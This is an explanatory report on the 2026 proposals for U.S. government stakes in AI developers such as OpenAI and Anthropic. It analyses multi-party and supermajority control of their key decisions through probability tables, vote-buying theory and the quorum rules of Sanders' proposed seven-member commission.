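# Multi-Party and Supermajority Control of Publicly Held AI Developers

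## Government stakes in AI companies and the case for requiring several consents

A publicly held AI developer is an AI company or project that a government owns, partly owns, or steers through shares or board seats. Being listed on a stock exchange is not enough. China has had such developers for years. Its government invests in AI firms through state-backed venture funds, often with decision-making rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). In the United States, mostly specialists discussed the idea until 2026, when the president, a senator and the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, all spoke in favour of giving the public a share in the leading AI companies. They differ widely on how large the share should be, and only the senator has proposed a bill that specifies who would cast its votes.

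One way to settle it is a multi-key design, in which important decisions need the consent of several separate people or bodies, called keyholders. The simplest example is a bank vault that opens only when two employees each turn a key. The same approach could apply to a company in which the state holds shares, or to a single government-run AI project of the kind some proposals describe.

### The talks of 2026

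Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which made the talks public on 4 June 2026. The discussions centred on companies ceding shares voluntarily, with the returns funding a public purpose such as a dividend for every household. Trump confirmed the talks the next day aboard Air Force One, describing an arrangement in which the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies", according to Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). Advocates in the industry had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

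Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed ten times as much in a bill he introduced on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and place the shares in a fund run by a seven-member commission. Munis (2026) reported in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* that the bill had no cosponsors and little chance of passing. Altman had met Sanders earlier that month and told him that he agreed with public equity in AI companies but could not support 50%.

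On 2 July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Altman proposed having every leading American developer contribute the same share to a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays that state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, seems not to have joined the discussions. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS in June that the company was not talking to the administration about equity, and a Reuters source said the same in July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

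The government acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 subsidy law. No equivalent statute covers AI developers, so a deal with them would likely require an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The cabinet had not settled on how to hold the equity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting the equity into Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children. As of July the White House had published no details. On 1 October, four months after his remarks on Air Force One, Trump told *TIME* that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. "I might. Maybe I could do that," he said, as quoted in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*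 (Stan, 2026).

The option should be taken seriously because the same administration has bought into many other companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts roughly 20 private companies in which the administration holds equity, warrants (rights to buy shares later) or special "golden" shares.

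### How shares turn into control

Each ordinary share in a company carries a vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect the board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the company, and can dismiss them. Shareholders also vote directly on a few large matters such as mergers, but they have no right to give the company's staff orders. A government that owns shares therefore has to act mainly through the board, and its influence depends on the size of its holding. With 5% of the votes, it cannot elect a director whom the other shareholders oppose. If it holds 50%, the others cannot outvote it, and it wins whenever even one of them votes with it or doesn't vote.

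Contracts and company charters can give a shareholder more or less voting power than its ownership stake would suggest. The U.S. government holds 9.9% of Intel but has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The difference is greater at OpenAI, where the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation claims about 26% of the equity but has almost complete control over who sits on the board through a special class of stock, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

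An owner can also hold a veto over specified decisions. U.S. Steel gave the government such a veto, called a golden share, to win approval for its merger with the Japanese company Nippon Steel. The government can use it to block plant closures and certain other business decisions, but not to run the company. A veto can also give its holder influence over decisions it doesn't cover, because the holder can offer consent to one thing in exchange for another.

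So the percentage alone is not very informative. Congress would have to decide whether the government should exercise governance rights in AI companies or remain a passive investor, a choice the Congressional Research Service set out in its August report, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI's Potential Wealth Boom*. Sen. Bernie Sanders has chosen governance rights. The commission in his bill would use its voting shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to his release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

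### The decisions worth guarding

An AI developer makes thousands of decisions that need no second signature. Six matter far more than the rest:

- Training a new model. This commits the computing power and largely fixes what the model will be able to do.
- Deploying the model internally. A developer can put a model to work on its own research and operations before anyone outside knows that it exists.
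- Releasing it. Once customers have access, or can download the model itself, misuse becomes harder to prevent and a release may be impossible to reverse.
- Granting governments access. The US Department of War and Anthropic clashed over military use in early 2026, an episode from which The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* starts its discussion of state control.
- Changing its instructions. Developers train and direct their models to follow standing rules about what to refuse, whom to obey and how to treat disputed subjects. One edit can alter the answers that every user receives.
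- Appointing the chief executive, who will ordinarily make or delegate the other five decisions.

Ordinary company law clearly assigns only the last of these decisions to the board. Management makes the rest unless the directors take them up or the charter reserves them. Dividing board seats among several parties could therefore still leave a chief executive free to deploy a model internally or rewrite its instructions alone. The rules have to name each decision that requires several consents.

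### One leader with the state's votes

In the existing American deals, executive departments hold the government's shares. The Department of Defense is the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, with 15%, and the Department of Commerce holds the Intel stake. The president can dismiss the heads of both departments at will, so in practice one person can direct whatever votes the government has.

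With an AI developer, the fear is that a president whose government holds half the shares could replace directors until the board appointed a compliant chief executive. That executive could give a security service a model withheld from everyone else, or change the instructions of a widely used model so that it favoured the government. Political control of a capable enough AI model is more dangerous than political control of a steel company because the model can do work, such as surveillance or hacking, that would otherwise take many people, some of whom might refuse. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the Sanders plan on related grounds, warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system.

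The first of two good replies is that nobody in the White House has proposed taking anything like half the shares, and a 5% stake on Intel's terms would give a president almost no formal power over the company. This seems right, though a later stake could have different terms.

The second reply, that governments already have strong powers over AI developers without owning shares, is harder to answer. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them. In early July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A president with such powers may have little need for a board seat, and a multi-key design that covers only the shares would not limit them. But these powers mostly let a government stop things. A regulator can hold back a release much more easily than it can order a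 company to train a particular model or change what the model tells its users. Control of the board would add the power to direct the company, and that power is the strongest reason to fear control by a single leader.

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge raised a separate objection to government stakes, telling NOTUS that a government might be less willing to enforce safety rules if enforcement reduced the value of its investment. Requiring consent from several parties would not solve this problem, since all of them could share an interest in a high share price.

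Requiring several consents could make it harder to seize control. If releasing a model, for example, takes the agreement of several people whom no one person can appoint or dismiss, a leader who wants to misuse the company has to win over or replace enough of them. The requirement also delays decisions and sometimes prevents them. The effect of a disagreement depends on which action needs consent. When too few keyholders agree, a rule that five of seven must approve a release keeps the model inside the company, while a rule that five of seven must agree to halt a training run lets the run continue.

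### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | A voting threshold above one half | The US Senate consents to a treaty by two thirds of the senators present |
| Blocking minority | The smallest group that can stop a decision under a given threshold | Three members, where five of seven must agree |
| Party cap | A legal limit on how many members of a board may belong to one political party | At most three of the five members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator |
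| Quorum | The number of members who must take part before a body can act | A board of seven with a quorum of four cannot act after four resignations |
| Default outcome | What happens when the keyholders fail to agree | The model stays unreleased |
| Capture | Control of a body by one person, party or interest that uses it for its own ends | A minister has the state broadcaster drop stories that embarrass him |
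| Shared capture | Control of a body by several parties that divide its posts among themselves | Two parties split the directorships of a state bank and leave each other's half alone |
| Gridlock | Persistent failure to decide because nobody can gather the required consents | An evenly split board puts off the same ruling at every meeting |
| Deniable influence | Steering a body through appointments, budgets, calls or threats that leave no recorded vote | An official rings a director before a meeting and brings up next year's funding |
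| For-cause removal | A rule that allows an official's dismissal only for stated failings, and never for disagreement | A commissioner can lose the post for neglecting it but not for voting against the president |
| Independent trustee | A person with a legal power over a company, such as electing directors, and no financial stake in it | A retired judge who elects two directors and owns no shares |

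### Who could hold the keys

A second consent adds protection only if the second keyholder is independent of the first. Four kinds of keyholder recur in proposals and existing institutions, and their independence comes from different sources.

Political parties compete for the same voters, which gives each a reason to expose the other's abuses. The US Federal Election Commission relies on this rivalry. But rivals can also agree to divide the posts between themselves.

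Branches of government have separate legal powers. For example, the president nominates officials and the Senate confirms them. Congress can also limit what the executive may buy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee filed a defence bill with a dedicated account for one Pentagon office's equity investments, limited to critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026). The account could not be used to buy shares in an AI developer. This separation of powers is a weaker check when one party controls both the presidency and Congress.

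States are the most independent of one another, since no government can dismiss another's ministers. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands share control of the uranium enrichment company URENCO on this basis. But states' interests can also diverge the most, and a company that needs consent from all of them may wait a long time for a decision.

Independent trustees do not need to win votes or earn dividends. Anthropic gives such trustees a role in choosing its board. Their independence depends heavily on who selects them, who can remove them and whether they learn enough about the company to know when to refuse consent.

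### Three possible results

Every multi-key design is meant to protect an institution from capture. A fair test needs a case in which somebody tried to take control, because a board that nobody has tried to seize provides little evidence that its safeguards work. The test must also account for shared capture, in which no single party dominates but the institution still serves the parties instead of the public.

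Gridlock is the best-known drawback of requiring several consents, and the easiest to observe, because tied votes, empty seats and missed deadlines all leave records. A body is gridlocked when it can no longer make the decisions it was created to make. A party that withholds consent to a dangerous release is doing its job, so a refusal alone does not show gridlock.

Deniable influence is much harder to see. A leader who cannot win the vote may apply pressure through the budget or the next round of appointments, and the minutes will still show an independent decision. Researchers have to look for evidence in court cases, leaked conversations and unexplained resignations. Even the ownership of government shareholdings can be difficult to trace. Fortune (2026) found that there are no public securities filings for the state's stakes in unlisted companies, such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements.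 OpenAI and Anthropic were also still unlisted when the talks about government shares became public.

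## What voting thresholds do to capture and deadlock

Raising a voting threshold makes it harder for captured board members to push a decision through and easier for them to block one. To show how fast each effect grows, this example assumes a board of seven, the size of the commission in the Sanders bill, where outside interests capture each member with probability 0.3. That figure is invented for illustration. The captures are independent, so one member's capture doesn't change the probability that another is captured.

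### Seven members captured one by one

The number of captured members, X, follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(7, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁷⁻ᵏ

C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of seven. There are 35 ways to pick four, and each has probability 0.3⁴ × 0.7³ = 0.00278, so the chance of exactly four captured members is 9.72%. The same steps give 2.50% for exactly five, 0.36% for six and 0.02% for seven.

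If a decision needs four votes, captured members can pass it alone whenever at least four members are captured. The probability of that is 9.72 + 2.50 + 0.36 + 0.02 = 12.6%. It falls to 2.9% with a threshold of five, because the first term drops out, and to 0.4% with a threshold of six.

Any 8 − q members can block a decision that needs q votes, so the number needed to block falls from four to three to two as q rises from four to six. The chance of exactly three captured members is 22.7%, and of exactly two, 31.8%. Adding these one at a time to the chance of four or more gives the last column below.

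| Votes needed | Captured members can pass a decision alone | Blocking minority | Captured members can block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6% | 4 | 12.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 3 | 35.3% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 2 | 67.1% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1 | 91.8% |

Raising the threshold from four votes to five cuts the risk that captured members can pass a decision by about three quarters, but nearly triples the risk that they can block one. The five-vote rule also gives much less protection when capture is common. If each member's chance of capture were 0.5 instead of 0.3, captured members could pass a decision under this rule 22.7% of the time.

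### One patron with four seats

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose a single patron, perhaps a president or a party leader, controls four of the seven seats, and whoever captures the patron gets all four votes. The patron's chance of capture is 0.3 and the other three members are as before, so each seat's individual chance of capture is unchanged.

- With four votes needed, the patron's seats are enough, and the other three members cannot reach four without them. The chance of a captured approval is 30%.
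- With five needed, the patron's four seats must find at least one captured member among the other three. The chance is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7³) = 19.7%.
- With six needed, they must find at least two. The chance is 0.3 × (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³) = 6.5%.

The number of separately controlled seats affects the chance of capture more than the total number of seats. A five-vote rule leaves a 19.7% chance of capture when a patron controls several seats, compared with 12.6% under a bare majority rule without a patron. Adding seats does not help if the patron gets his share of them. If he controls eight seats on a board of fifteen, the chance under majority rule is still 30%. Three independent members deciding by majority would have a lower chance, 21.6%.

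The patron makes captured vetoes rarer at the higher thresholds, 31.9% at five votes and 45.1% at six. On average 2.1 members are captured with or without him, but with him they tend to be captured together or not at all. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) describes a similar effect on competence. Where a few managers appoint most of the successors, the quality of the staff varies more, because each manager's good or bad judgment of people affects many posts.

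Keyholders can also duplicate one another without any patron. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) defines a "veto player" as a person or body whose agreement a change requires. He shows that a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no constraint, since any change the others all prefer will suit that player too. His example is the French president, whose signature on government ordinances is a real obstacle only when the president and the parliamentary majority come from different camps. Similarly, a board gains no protection by adding a like-minded eighth member.

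### When somebody is buying the votes

The example treats capture as random, but a real buyer chooses whom to approach. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that paying for more than a bare majority can be cheaper when an opponent gets the last chance to buy back some of the votes.

Suppose a buyer wants a seven-member board to approve something by majority vote, the members have no preference, and a rival would spend up to 60 to prevent it. If the buyer bribes only four members, the rival needs to win back just one, so each of the four must get 60, for a total of 240. If the buyer bribes five, the rival must win back two, so 30 each is enough, for a total of 150. Bribing six costs 20 each, or 120. Bribing all seven costs 15 each, or 105, because the rival must then win back four. The cheapest way to buy this vote produces a unanimous board, so a lopsided result is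 poor evidence that nobody interfered.

*Sequential Legislative Lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) extended the model to other voting rules. When members care only about the money and all have equal votes, the buyer who moves first must be ready to spend a fixed multiple, called the hurdle factor, of the most the rival would spend. This factor is the number of members divided by the number of votes needed to block the decision if the first buyer wants it passed, or by the number needed to pass it if the first buyer wants it stopped.

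| Votes needed, of seven | Multiple of the rival's limit needed to buy approval | Multiple needed to buy rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.17 |

The same calculation also works when members have unequal powers. In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The multiple there is about 6.43 for passing a resolution and 1 for stopping one.

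These are multiples of what somebody else will spend in defence. If nobody will spend anything, even a factor of 3.5 gives no protection, and the public that would suffer from a bad decision about an AI model has no lobbyist to make a counter-offer. A buyer without rivals also sometimes bribes more than a bare majority. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives an example with three members who dislike a proposal, in which bribing all three costs less than bribing two. This is because a member who knows his vote will be decisive wants full compensation for the result, but will accept less if his vote might not be needed.

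The model depends on a strict order of play. Each buyer moves once, the second sees the first one's offers, and everyone can see how members vote. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, cite the objection that nothing stops rival lobbyists from making their offers at the same time. They tested both versions on 162 students in Zurich, who played the buyers while a computer played the voters. The students did buy supermajorities, and when the stakes or the voters' leanings changed, the number of votes they bought mostly rose or fell as the theory predicts. But the theory poorly predicted the exact number and size of their bribes. In the scenario where winning was most expensive but still profitable, about a third of the first movers offered nothing. The predictions were even less accurate when both buyers made their offers at the same time. Banks (2000), in *Buying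 Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, also found that one condition for bare majorities in the original mathematics was wrong, and Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, fixed it by adding an assumption. None of this overturns the main result, though I would not use the multiples as price estimates.

A secret ballot would make bribery riskier, since the briber could not check who had voted as agreed. It would also keep the public from learning who approved a dangerous release.

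### Choosing the threshold

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) gives the classic account of how many people should have to agree to a decision. It considers one person choosing a voting rule for a group, who faces both external costs and decision costs. External costs are the harms that person expects from other people's decisions. These fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, since nobody would knowingly consent to being harmed. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the threshold. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

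Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity because members can hold out for concessions. When a decision needs only four of seven votes, members can refuse an excessive demand and seek someone else's vote instead. They lose that option when all seven must agree, so each member can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about a simple majority, and they conclude that a group should use stricter rules for decisions that could do more harm. By that reasoning, an AI developer's seven-member board might require four votes to approve a budget but six to let customers download a model.

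The theory assumes that people choosing a voting rule cannot predict which side of later votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock admit that it has little relevance where permanent blocs exist and one of them has a clear advantage when the rules are written. A governing party designing a board with party seats closely resembles that case. The theory also applies less well to a company than to a town, where the voters bear the costs of their decisions. Most people whom an AI model could harm have no seat on its developer's board, so even requiring unanimous consent would leave them exposed.

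Honest members also make mistakes, and a higher threshold reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong rejections. Sah, drawing on his work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz, compares an organisation in which two managers must both approve a project with one in which either can approve it alone. Suppose each manager wrongly accepts 30% of bad projects and wrongly rejects 30% of good ones. Requiring both approvals cuts the share of bad projects accepted to 9% but raises the share of good ones rejected to 51%. If either manager can approve alone, the organisation accepts 51% of bad projects and rejects 9% of good ones.

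Sah also gives a formula for the best threshold in a committee. If each of seven members rejects 30% of good proposals and approves 30% of bad ones, every yes vote multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and every no vote divides them by 7/3. A 4–3 vote in favor therefore multiplies the odds by 7/3, or 2.33, a 5–2 vote by (7/3)³, or 12.7, and a 6–1 vote by (7/3)⁵, or 69. The committee should approve a proposal when this multiplier exceeds R, the expected loss from bad proposals divided by the expected gain from good ones if it approved everything.

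If half of all proposed releases are dangerous, and a dangerous one does ten times as much harm as a safe one does good, then R is 10 and the best rule is to require five votes. If only one release in ten is dangerous but the harm is a hundred times the benefit, R is 11.1 and five votes is still best. If the harm is instead a thousand times the benefit, R is 111 and unanimity is best. People who disagree about the right threshold may actually be disagreeing about how much harm a dangerous release would do.

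All this assumes that members are equally able, vote honestly and make their mistakes independently. If all seven rely on the same briefing from management, their mistakes will coincide and the fifth yes vote will add very little information. Extra approvals can also make each approver less careful. In Sah's two-manager comparison, a manager whose approval is final should typically apply a stricter standard than one whose approvals a second manager will check. Strict screening can also block good ideas when they are unfamiliar. Sah recalls that nearly all the major office-equipment companies failed to see a market for photocopying, and if Xerox had needed their consent, it might never have sold a copier.

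### What happens when the votes fall short

A voting threshold protects whatever happens when too few people agree. In Tsebelis's theory that is the status quo, which becomes harder to change as veto players multiply, as their preferences move apart, or as the threshold within a body rises. Eventually, no change is acceptable to enough of them. His example of the reverse is the European Union, where hundreds of stalled single-market measures became possible within five years after the Single European Act of 1987 let ministers decide many questions by qualified majority instead of unanimity. Tsebelis points out that whether such stability is good depends entirely on whether one likes the status quo.

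The people who write an AI developer's rules can choose what happens when a vote falls short of the threshold. If a training run needs five of seven votes to go ahead, three doubters can prevent it, so the threshold favors caution. The same threshold favors management if the run goes ahead unless five members object, because three members can keep it going by not objecting.

The chance of capture also depends on the default. If the board must approve a run, an interest that wants a reckless one to go ahead needs five captured members, and the chance of that is 2.9%. If the board must object to stop the run, the interest needs only three, and the chance rises to 35.3%. For a rival company that wanted to hold the developer back, these chances would be reversed. A proposal for "a five-vote supermajority" that doesn't state the default therefore omits the more important part of the rule.

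Empty seats make the default harder to change when the number of votes required is fixed. Tsebelis notes that when a parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members and a third of them are absent, three quarters of those present must agree. On a seven-seat board that needs five votes, two vacancies mean the remaining members must be unanimous, and a third vacancy makes any decision impossible. Someone who prefers the default can therefore preserve it by leaving seats unfilled, without capturing any member. The US Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes to act, has the same weakness.

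Management has a further advantage if it decides what the board votes on. Tsebelis shows that whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can pick their favorite among the options the others would accept. An executive could offer the board a choice between one training plan and none, or avoid a vote by describing a new run as the continuation of an old one. Some proposals for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) include votes at checkpoints during training. These would make it harder to avoid a vote by relabeling a run, because continuing a run would also require new consent.

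Tsebelis's basic model treats the list of veto players as fixed, but in practice people who keep losing to a veto may get rid of it. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that institutions with strong vetoes, such as some upper houses of parliament, were more likely to be weakened or abolished unless their political make-up consistently matched that of the other institutions. A deadlocked body can also lose power without any formal change. Tsebelis argues that when a political system cannot produce new laws, judges and bureaucrats may make the rules themselves. In a company with a deadlocked board, the managers whom the board was supposed to control are best placed to step in.

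### Many keys to start, one key to stop

If any one of seven members can permanently stop a training run, it can continue only if all seven go along. A rule that five votes can start the run then has little effect, because either of the two members who voted against it can end it immediately. This is a problem with the otherwise appealing compromise of requiring several consents to start something dangerous and letting any one keyholder stop it.

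Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why giving each person a key that works alone leads to mistakes even when everyone means well. The action will be taken too often, because the person who most overrates its benefits is the likeliest to act. They use this to argue for deferring to the group. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that conclusion and quotes their own concession that history does not clearly support such deference. The statistical point holds either way, and it applies to stopping as much as to starting. If seven members each hold a stop key, the most easily alarmed member decides whether to stop.

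Suppose each member independently raises a false alarm over a safe run 5% of the time and recognises a dangerous one 60% of the time. The last column below is based on the earlier 30% chance of capture.

| Votes needed to stop | Board stops a safe run by mistake | Board misses a real danger | Captured members can force a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 0.2% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 1.9% | 67.1% |
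| 3 | 0.4% | 9.6% | 35.3% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 29.0% | 12.6% |

A single-key rule, which lets any one keyholder stop a run, almost never misses a danger, but it stops nearly a third of safe runs. If mistakes are independent across ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false stop is 97%. Requiring a second vote removes most of the false alarms and still catches 98% of the dangers, which looks worthwhile on these numbers. It protects much less against capture. One captured keyholder can demand concessions from the company by threatening to stop its runs under a single-key rule, for the reason Buchanan and Tullock gave about unanimity, and two can do so under a two-key rule.

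The damage a false alarm does depends on what it stops. Pausing a training run wastes time and computing power, while switching off a model that hospitals or the armed forces rely on could hurt people. A stop key is useless once anyone can download the model, so the safeguards on a public release have to apply before it happens.

Making the single-key stop temporary would limit the damage. Each of the seven members could be allowed to pause a run once, for three days, which would cap the total delay at 21 days. A captured member could then delay the run by three days but could not end it alone. The charter would still need a default for when a pause expires. If the run resumes unless four members vote to end it, the board misses 29% of real dangers, as in the last row of the table, unless new evidence emerges during the pause. If the run stays stopped unless five members vote to resume, three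 members can keep it stopped. The board then misses only 9.6% of real dangers, but captured members can hold up a safe run 35.3% of the time.

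## The Sanders bill and its seven-member commission

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would put half the shares of every large AI company into a public fund. A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury, would cast the fund's votes. The president, the Senate and the leaders of both chambers would all help choose the seven commissioners, but the bill does not specify how many of them must agree before the commission acts. Under the default rule that courts have usually used, the votes of three commissioners could be enough.

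### Half of every class of shares

The bill covers any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

Each company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would have to issue 100 new shares to the government, leaving the existing owners with half of the 200 total. If it later issued more shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund.

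The tax applies proportionally to each class of stock, so the fund would apparently receive half of the special class that OpenAI's foundation uses to control the board. That would be enough to block the foundation's choices.

### Seven seats and two list-writers

The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing each from a list that a congressional leader submits.

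| Seat | Who writes the list | Committee whose chair and ranking member the leader must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader | None |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House | None |
| Labor interests | Senate majority leader | Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Management of a large fund | Speaker of the House | House Ways and Means |
| Artificial intelligence | Senate majority leader | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
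| Privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House | House Judiciary |
| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader | Senate Armed Services |

The Senate majority leader writes four lists, the Speaker three and the minority leaders none. Sanders described "a list of bipartisan names" when he announced the bill, but the text doesn't require any list to include someone from the other party. The ranking member, who is the minority party's senior member on a committee, gets early notice of the names and a chance to object, but cannot add or strike a name. The lists have no minimum length, so a leader could send the president a single name.

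The bill allows at most four of the seven commissioners to come from one party. It reserves no seats for the other major party, so the remaining three could go to friendly independents or stay empty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has a similar cap. After President Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025, the law firm Kelley Drye pointed out in *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?* that the statute does not expressly require a president to appoint replacements from the opposition.

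*Commission Quorums*, a study of 76 federal commissions by Bednar and Phillips (2026), cites research by Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel which found that party caps meaningfully shape the ideological make-up of commissions. But on existing commissions, the opposition's Senate leader has by custom suggested names for the opposition's seats. The bill would give that job to the majority.

Commissioners would serve for five years. The bill does not stagger their terms, so if all seven took office in mid-2027, their terms would all end in mid-2032, and their successors' terms in mid-2037. The president elected in 2028 would then fill the whole commission, while the one elected in 2032 would fill only vacancies that arose mid-term. Many commissions let members stay on until their successors arrive, but this bill does not, so the commission could be left empty each time the terms end.

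The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after the bill was introduced, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about this type of protection.

The bill's conflict rules bar commissioners, their spouses and their dependents from owning any part of a covered company or sitting on its board. Anyone who worked for a covered company in the previous two years cannot join the commission, and commissioners cannot work for one until five years after they leave. These rules make it much harder for a company to reward a friendly commissioner with a job, but they do not protect against a commissioner's loyalty to a politician. They also shrink the pool of candidates for the AI seat, because an expert from a leading developer would have to leave the industry for about twelve years to serve a full term.

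Under one provision, the fund would pay the commission's costs, which should make it harder for Congress to pressure commissioners by threatening their budget.

### How few commissioners could act

The Supreme Court considered another law that didn't specify voting rules in *Federal Trade Commission v. Flotill Products, Inc.* (1967). The five-member FTC had charged Flotill with two violations of a price-discrimination law. Two commissioners left before the decision, and a new commissioner who had missed the oral argument declined to take part. The remaining three agreed on one violation but split 2–1 on the other. An appeals court refused to enforce the second finding because it considered two votes too few for a five-member commission.

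The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that when a statute is silent, a commission may follow the common-law rule, under which a simple majority of the body is a quorum and a majority of that quorum can act. A seven-member commission would have a quorum of four, and a majority of four is three. Three commissioners could therefore direct half the votes in every large AI company even if the fourth commissioner present objected.

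The party cap would not raise the number of votes needed for a decision. The appeals court had found it hard to believe that Congress meant to let two members speak for a politically balanced commission. The Supreme Court answered that almost all federal regulatory agencies had this kind of balance, whatever their voting rules, so the balance was no evidence of how many votes a decision needed.

Courts disagree about whether empty seats count toward the total. The table below shows the smallest group that could act under each approach when a bare quorum attends.

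| Commissioners in office | Votes needed if empty seats count | Votes needed if only sitting members count |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Commission cannot act | 2 |
| 1 | Commission cannot act | 1 |

Bednar and Phillips favor counting empty seats, and the wording of the Sanders bill also supports this. One appeals court counted only the sitting members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, but it relied on a clause, absent from the Sanders bill, that let the remaining members exercise all the commission's powers despite a vacancy.

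The commission might try to write itself a looser quorum rule. Another appeals court let the Securities and Exchange Commission do this because of its broad rule-making power, and the FTC loosened its own quorum rule in 2005. The Sanders bill lets the Treasury secretary make regulations for the tax but gives the commission no general rule-making power, so a quorum rule the commission wrote would be open to legal challenge.

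If all seven members attend, a decision takes four votes, so the three-vote problem arises mainly when seats are empty or members have to recuse themselves. Adding a sentence to the bill that requires five affirmative votes would fix it, but would also let three members block any action.

### One party in control, or two

If one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, as Republicans did when Sanders introduced the bill, its leaders would write all seven lists, its president would choose from them, and its senators could confirm the nominees by simple majority. The party would not need all seven seats, because the four filled from the Senate leader's lists could all go to party members, who would form a quorum by themselves, and any three of them could act. The minority could not stop this at any stage. Had the bill become law at once, President Trump and Republican leaders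 would have chosen the people who cast the public's votes.

Divided government constrains the president's party only if the opposition controls the Senate. If the opposition holds just the House, the Speaker writes three lists, but the president's party can fill its own four seats and decline to confirm anyone else. The opposition then can't prevent a decision.

An opposition Senate has much more power. Its leader writes four lists, and its members can reject nominees for the other three seats. The president must still make a nomination within 30 days of receiving each list, but the bill sets no penalty for missing that deadline and gives the leaders no deadline for submitting lists. Neither side could assemble a quorum alone, so they would have to bargain or leave the commission unable to act. This is the only one of these arrangements that reliably requires the consent of two parties.

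An inactive commission would leave half of each company's shares with nobody to vote them. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where a shareholders' meeting needs a majority of the voting shares to be represented unless the company has set a lower quorum. Private shareholders with exactly half would fall short, and the existing directors would stay in office. If the company went long enough without an annual meeting, a shareholder could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order one at which whoever attends counts as a quorum. Private shareholders could then elect the whole board. Politicians could therefore return a company to private control, without repealing anything, by keeping four commission seats empty.

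### A tie between the fund and everyone else

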